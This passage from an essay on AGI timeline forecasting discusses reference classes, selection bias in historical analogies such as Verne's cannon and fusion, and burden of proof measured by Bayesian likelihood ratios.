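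The period matters as much as the technology, since anyone who had made the same prediction about aeroplanes in 1860 would have been wrong. Karnofsky describes a similar problem with economic growth. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, which makes a sudden AI-driven explosion in growth look unlikely, and he says this makes him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036. But growth has mostly sped up over the whole of history, and one model that extends that pattern predicts explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. The two forecasts differ mainly in how far back their data goes.

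People also tend to choose cases because the outcome was striking. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, discusses a popular argument that AI will be harmless because people once worried about coffee and it turned out to be harmless. He replies that people also worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol. He argues that an example should change almost nobody's mind if someone found it by looking for cases on one side.

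How much a past failure should change a reader's odds depends on how the example was chosen. Suppose she doesn't know whether 20% or 80% of past technology forecasts failed. If she picks one at random and it failed, the odds in favour of 80% become four times as high. But someone who searches a hundred forecasts for a failure is almost certain to find one in either case, so his example should barely change her odds. Verne's cannon is even weaker evidence, because people chose it for its absurdity and Verne wasn't making a forecast.

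Alexander admits that his own side makes the same mistake. He once liked the AI researcher Stuart Russell's point that Rutherford dismissed nuclear power less than a day before Szilard saw how a chain reaction could work. That story shows only that a confident expert can be wrong, but experts who called perpetual motion impossible were right.

Davidson uses four reference classes to avoid relying on one favourite comparison. The table shows the first-year chance he takes from each and the chance of AGI by 2036 that it implies, for a forecast made at the end of 2020 that counts calendar years from 1956.

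| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 1/3000 to 1/50 | 0.5% to 12% |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% |
| Major technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 9% |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 6% |

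He considers the ambitious technologies most relevant, but his list has only 11 examples, all of them successes, so he adjusts for that bias by judgement. The conjectures have the best data, but he considers them least relevant because proving a theorem probably isn't much like building AGI. He uses the third class, transformative technologies, as a check on optimism. If scientists were working on ten of these and each had a 1-in-50 chance every year, the world would get a new one about every five years, far more often than it has.

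The case for preferring some reference classes is that forecasters who ignore past cases tend to trust their own plans too much, as the thesis students did. Some classes are also clearly better than others, since a large class whose members share a cause of failure is more useful than three famous failures. The case against is that AGI belongs to countless classes, and a forecaster can't tell which features matter without some theory of what makes AGI hard. Choosing a class then reopens the technical dispute it was supposed to avoid.

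Davidson's compromise of weighting several reference classes seems sensible, because it shows how much the estimate depends on which classes are chosen. Even his preferred class allows a 24-fold range of probabilities, so history does not supply one correct starting point. But none of his four classes, used this way, supports near-certainty that AGI will arrive by 2036 or that it will not arrive this century.

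### Who has the burden of proof

People often respond to forecasts of early AGI by saying that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Karnofsky first reacted the same way but came to reject this response. He thinks it usually rests on a simple comparison that makes the claim look unlikely. For example, someone who says her start-up will be the next Google has to explain why it differs from the huge number of start-ups that didn't become one.

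Bayes' rule measures the burden of proof as the likelihood ratio needed to move from the prior to the claimed probability. Karnofsky gave transformative AI about a 50% chance by 2060, while Davidson's prior for AGI by then was about 13%. Closing that gap requires evidence about seven times as likely to appear if AGI is coming by 2060 as if it isn't. One expert announcement with a ratio of 1.5 falls well short, but five independent ones with the same ratio would be enough. The burden is real, though Karnofsky is right that it isn't enormous.

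He also considers a much lower prior. If humanity will exist for 1,000 to 100,000 centuries, the chance that any given century is the most important is at most 1 in 1,000. He gives this century 15 to 30%, and admits that even after some adjustments the prior is about a hundred times too low to support that estimate. His main reply is that this century is already unusual, since the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history combined. Forecasts of AGI alone have a simpler defense, because AGI could arrive this century without making it the most important one.

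Karnofsky goes further in an email published as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (Marginal Revolution, 2022), writing that specific arguments for dates after 2100, including those from reference classes, are close to nonexistent. But Davidson's central estimate gives AGI only a 20% chance by 2100, which leaves 80% for later or never. Someone who expects a late date can start from that prior without a special argument, but still has to explain why recent progress in AI hasn't changed their mind.

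Fisher and Severini put the heavier burden of proof on people who expect AI to transform society. That is fair to those who call the change inevitable, since moving from Davidson's 20% by 2100 to 99% takes a likelihood ratio of about 400, while moving to 50% takes only 4. Confident sceptics also need strong evidence. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, puts the probability at 0.4%, while the most sceptical of the contest's judges put it at about 10%. To get from 10% to 0.4%, a reader needs evidence about 28 times as likely to appear if AGI isn't coming by 2043 as if it is. The paper's strict definition accounts for some of the difference, and its ten-step argument has to justify the rest.

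### Testing a historical analogy

Anyone who uses a past technology to argue about AGI should be able to pass three tests.

1. **Shared mechanism.** They can name what made the old forecast fail, and show that it also applies to AGI.
2. **Cases chosen blind.** They chose their cases by a rule, before looking at how the forecasts turned out.
3. **Counter-cases listed.** They also name the most similar cases that went the other way.

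A general resemblance doesn't pass the first test. One reader of Astral Codex Ten points out that comparing the war in Ukraine to the Second World War suggests stopping Russia early, while comparing it to the First suggests staying out for fear of escalation. Both earlier wars look similar enough to be persuasive, but which advice is right depends on whether Russia's leader would stop if left alone. Verne's gun failed because a shell can't move faster than the gas pushing it, and engineers can calculate that limit. To use the gun as an argument against language models, a sceptic would need to identify a comparable limit on what the models can learn and show that it lies below human ability.

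The second test is hard to meet with famous stories, but researchers can apply it to old lists. Davidson suggests collecting what people in 1920 thought would be important in the twentieth century, then checking whether his method would have given well-calibrated probabilities. Forecasters could also list every technology that experts now call near and score the whole list in twenty years.

Enthusiasts need the third test as much as sceptics do. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns readers to be suspicious of media claims about what can't happen soon. One of its examples is Wilbur Wright's pessimism about flight, but it gives his estimate as a thousand years, when he remembered it as fifty. The larger number makes the story more dramatic, though fifty years would also support the page's argument.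 Fusion is the obvious counterexample, because it has taken longer than many forecasters expected.

Fusion is a better comparison for AGI than Verne's gun is. Physicists knew that fusion was possible but not how many problems they would have controlling it, and AI researchers are in a similar position with AGI. However, fusion research was also short of money, whereas AI companies currently have plenty. The comparison therefore gives some reason to expect unforeseen technical delays, but much less reason to expect delays as long as fusion's.
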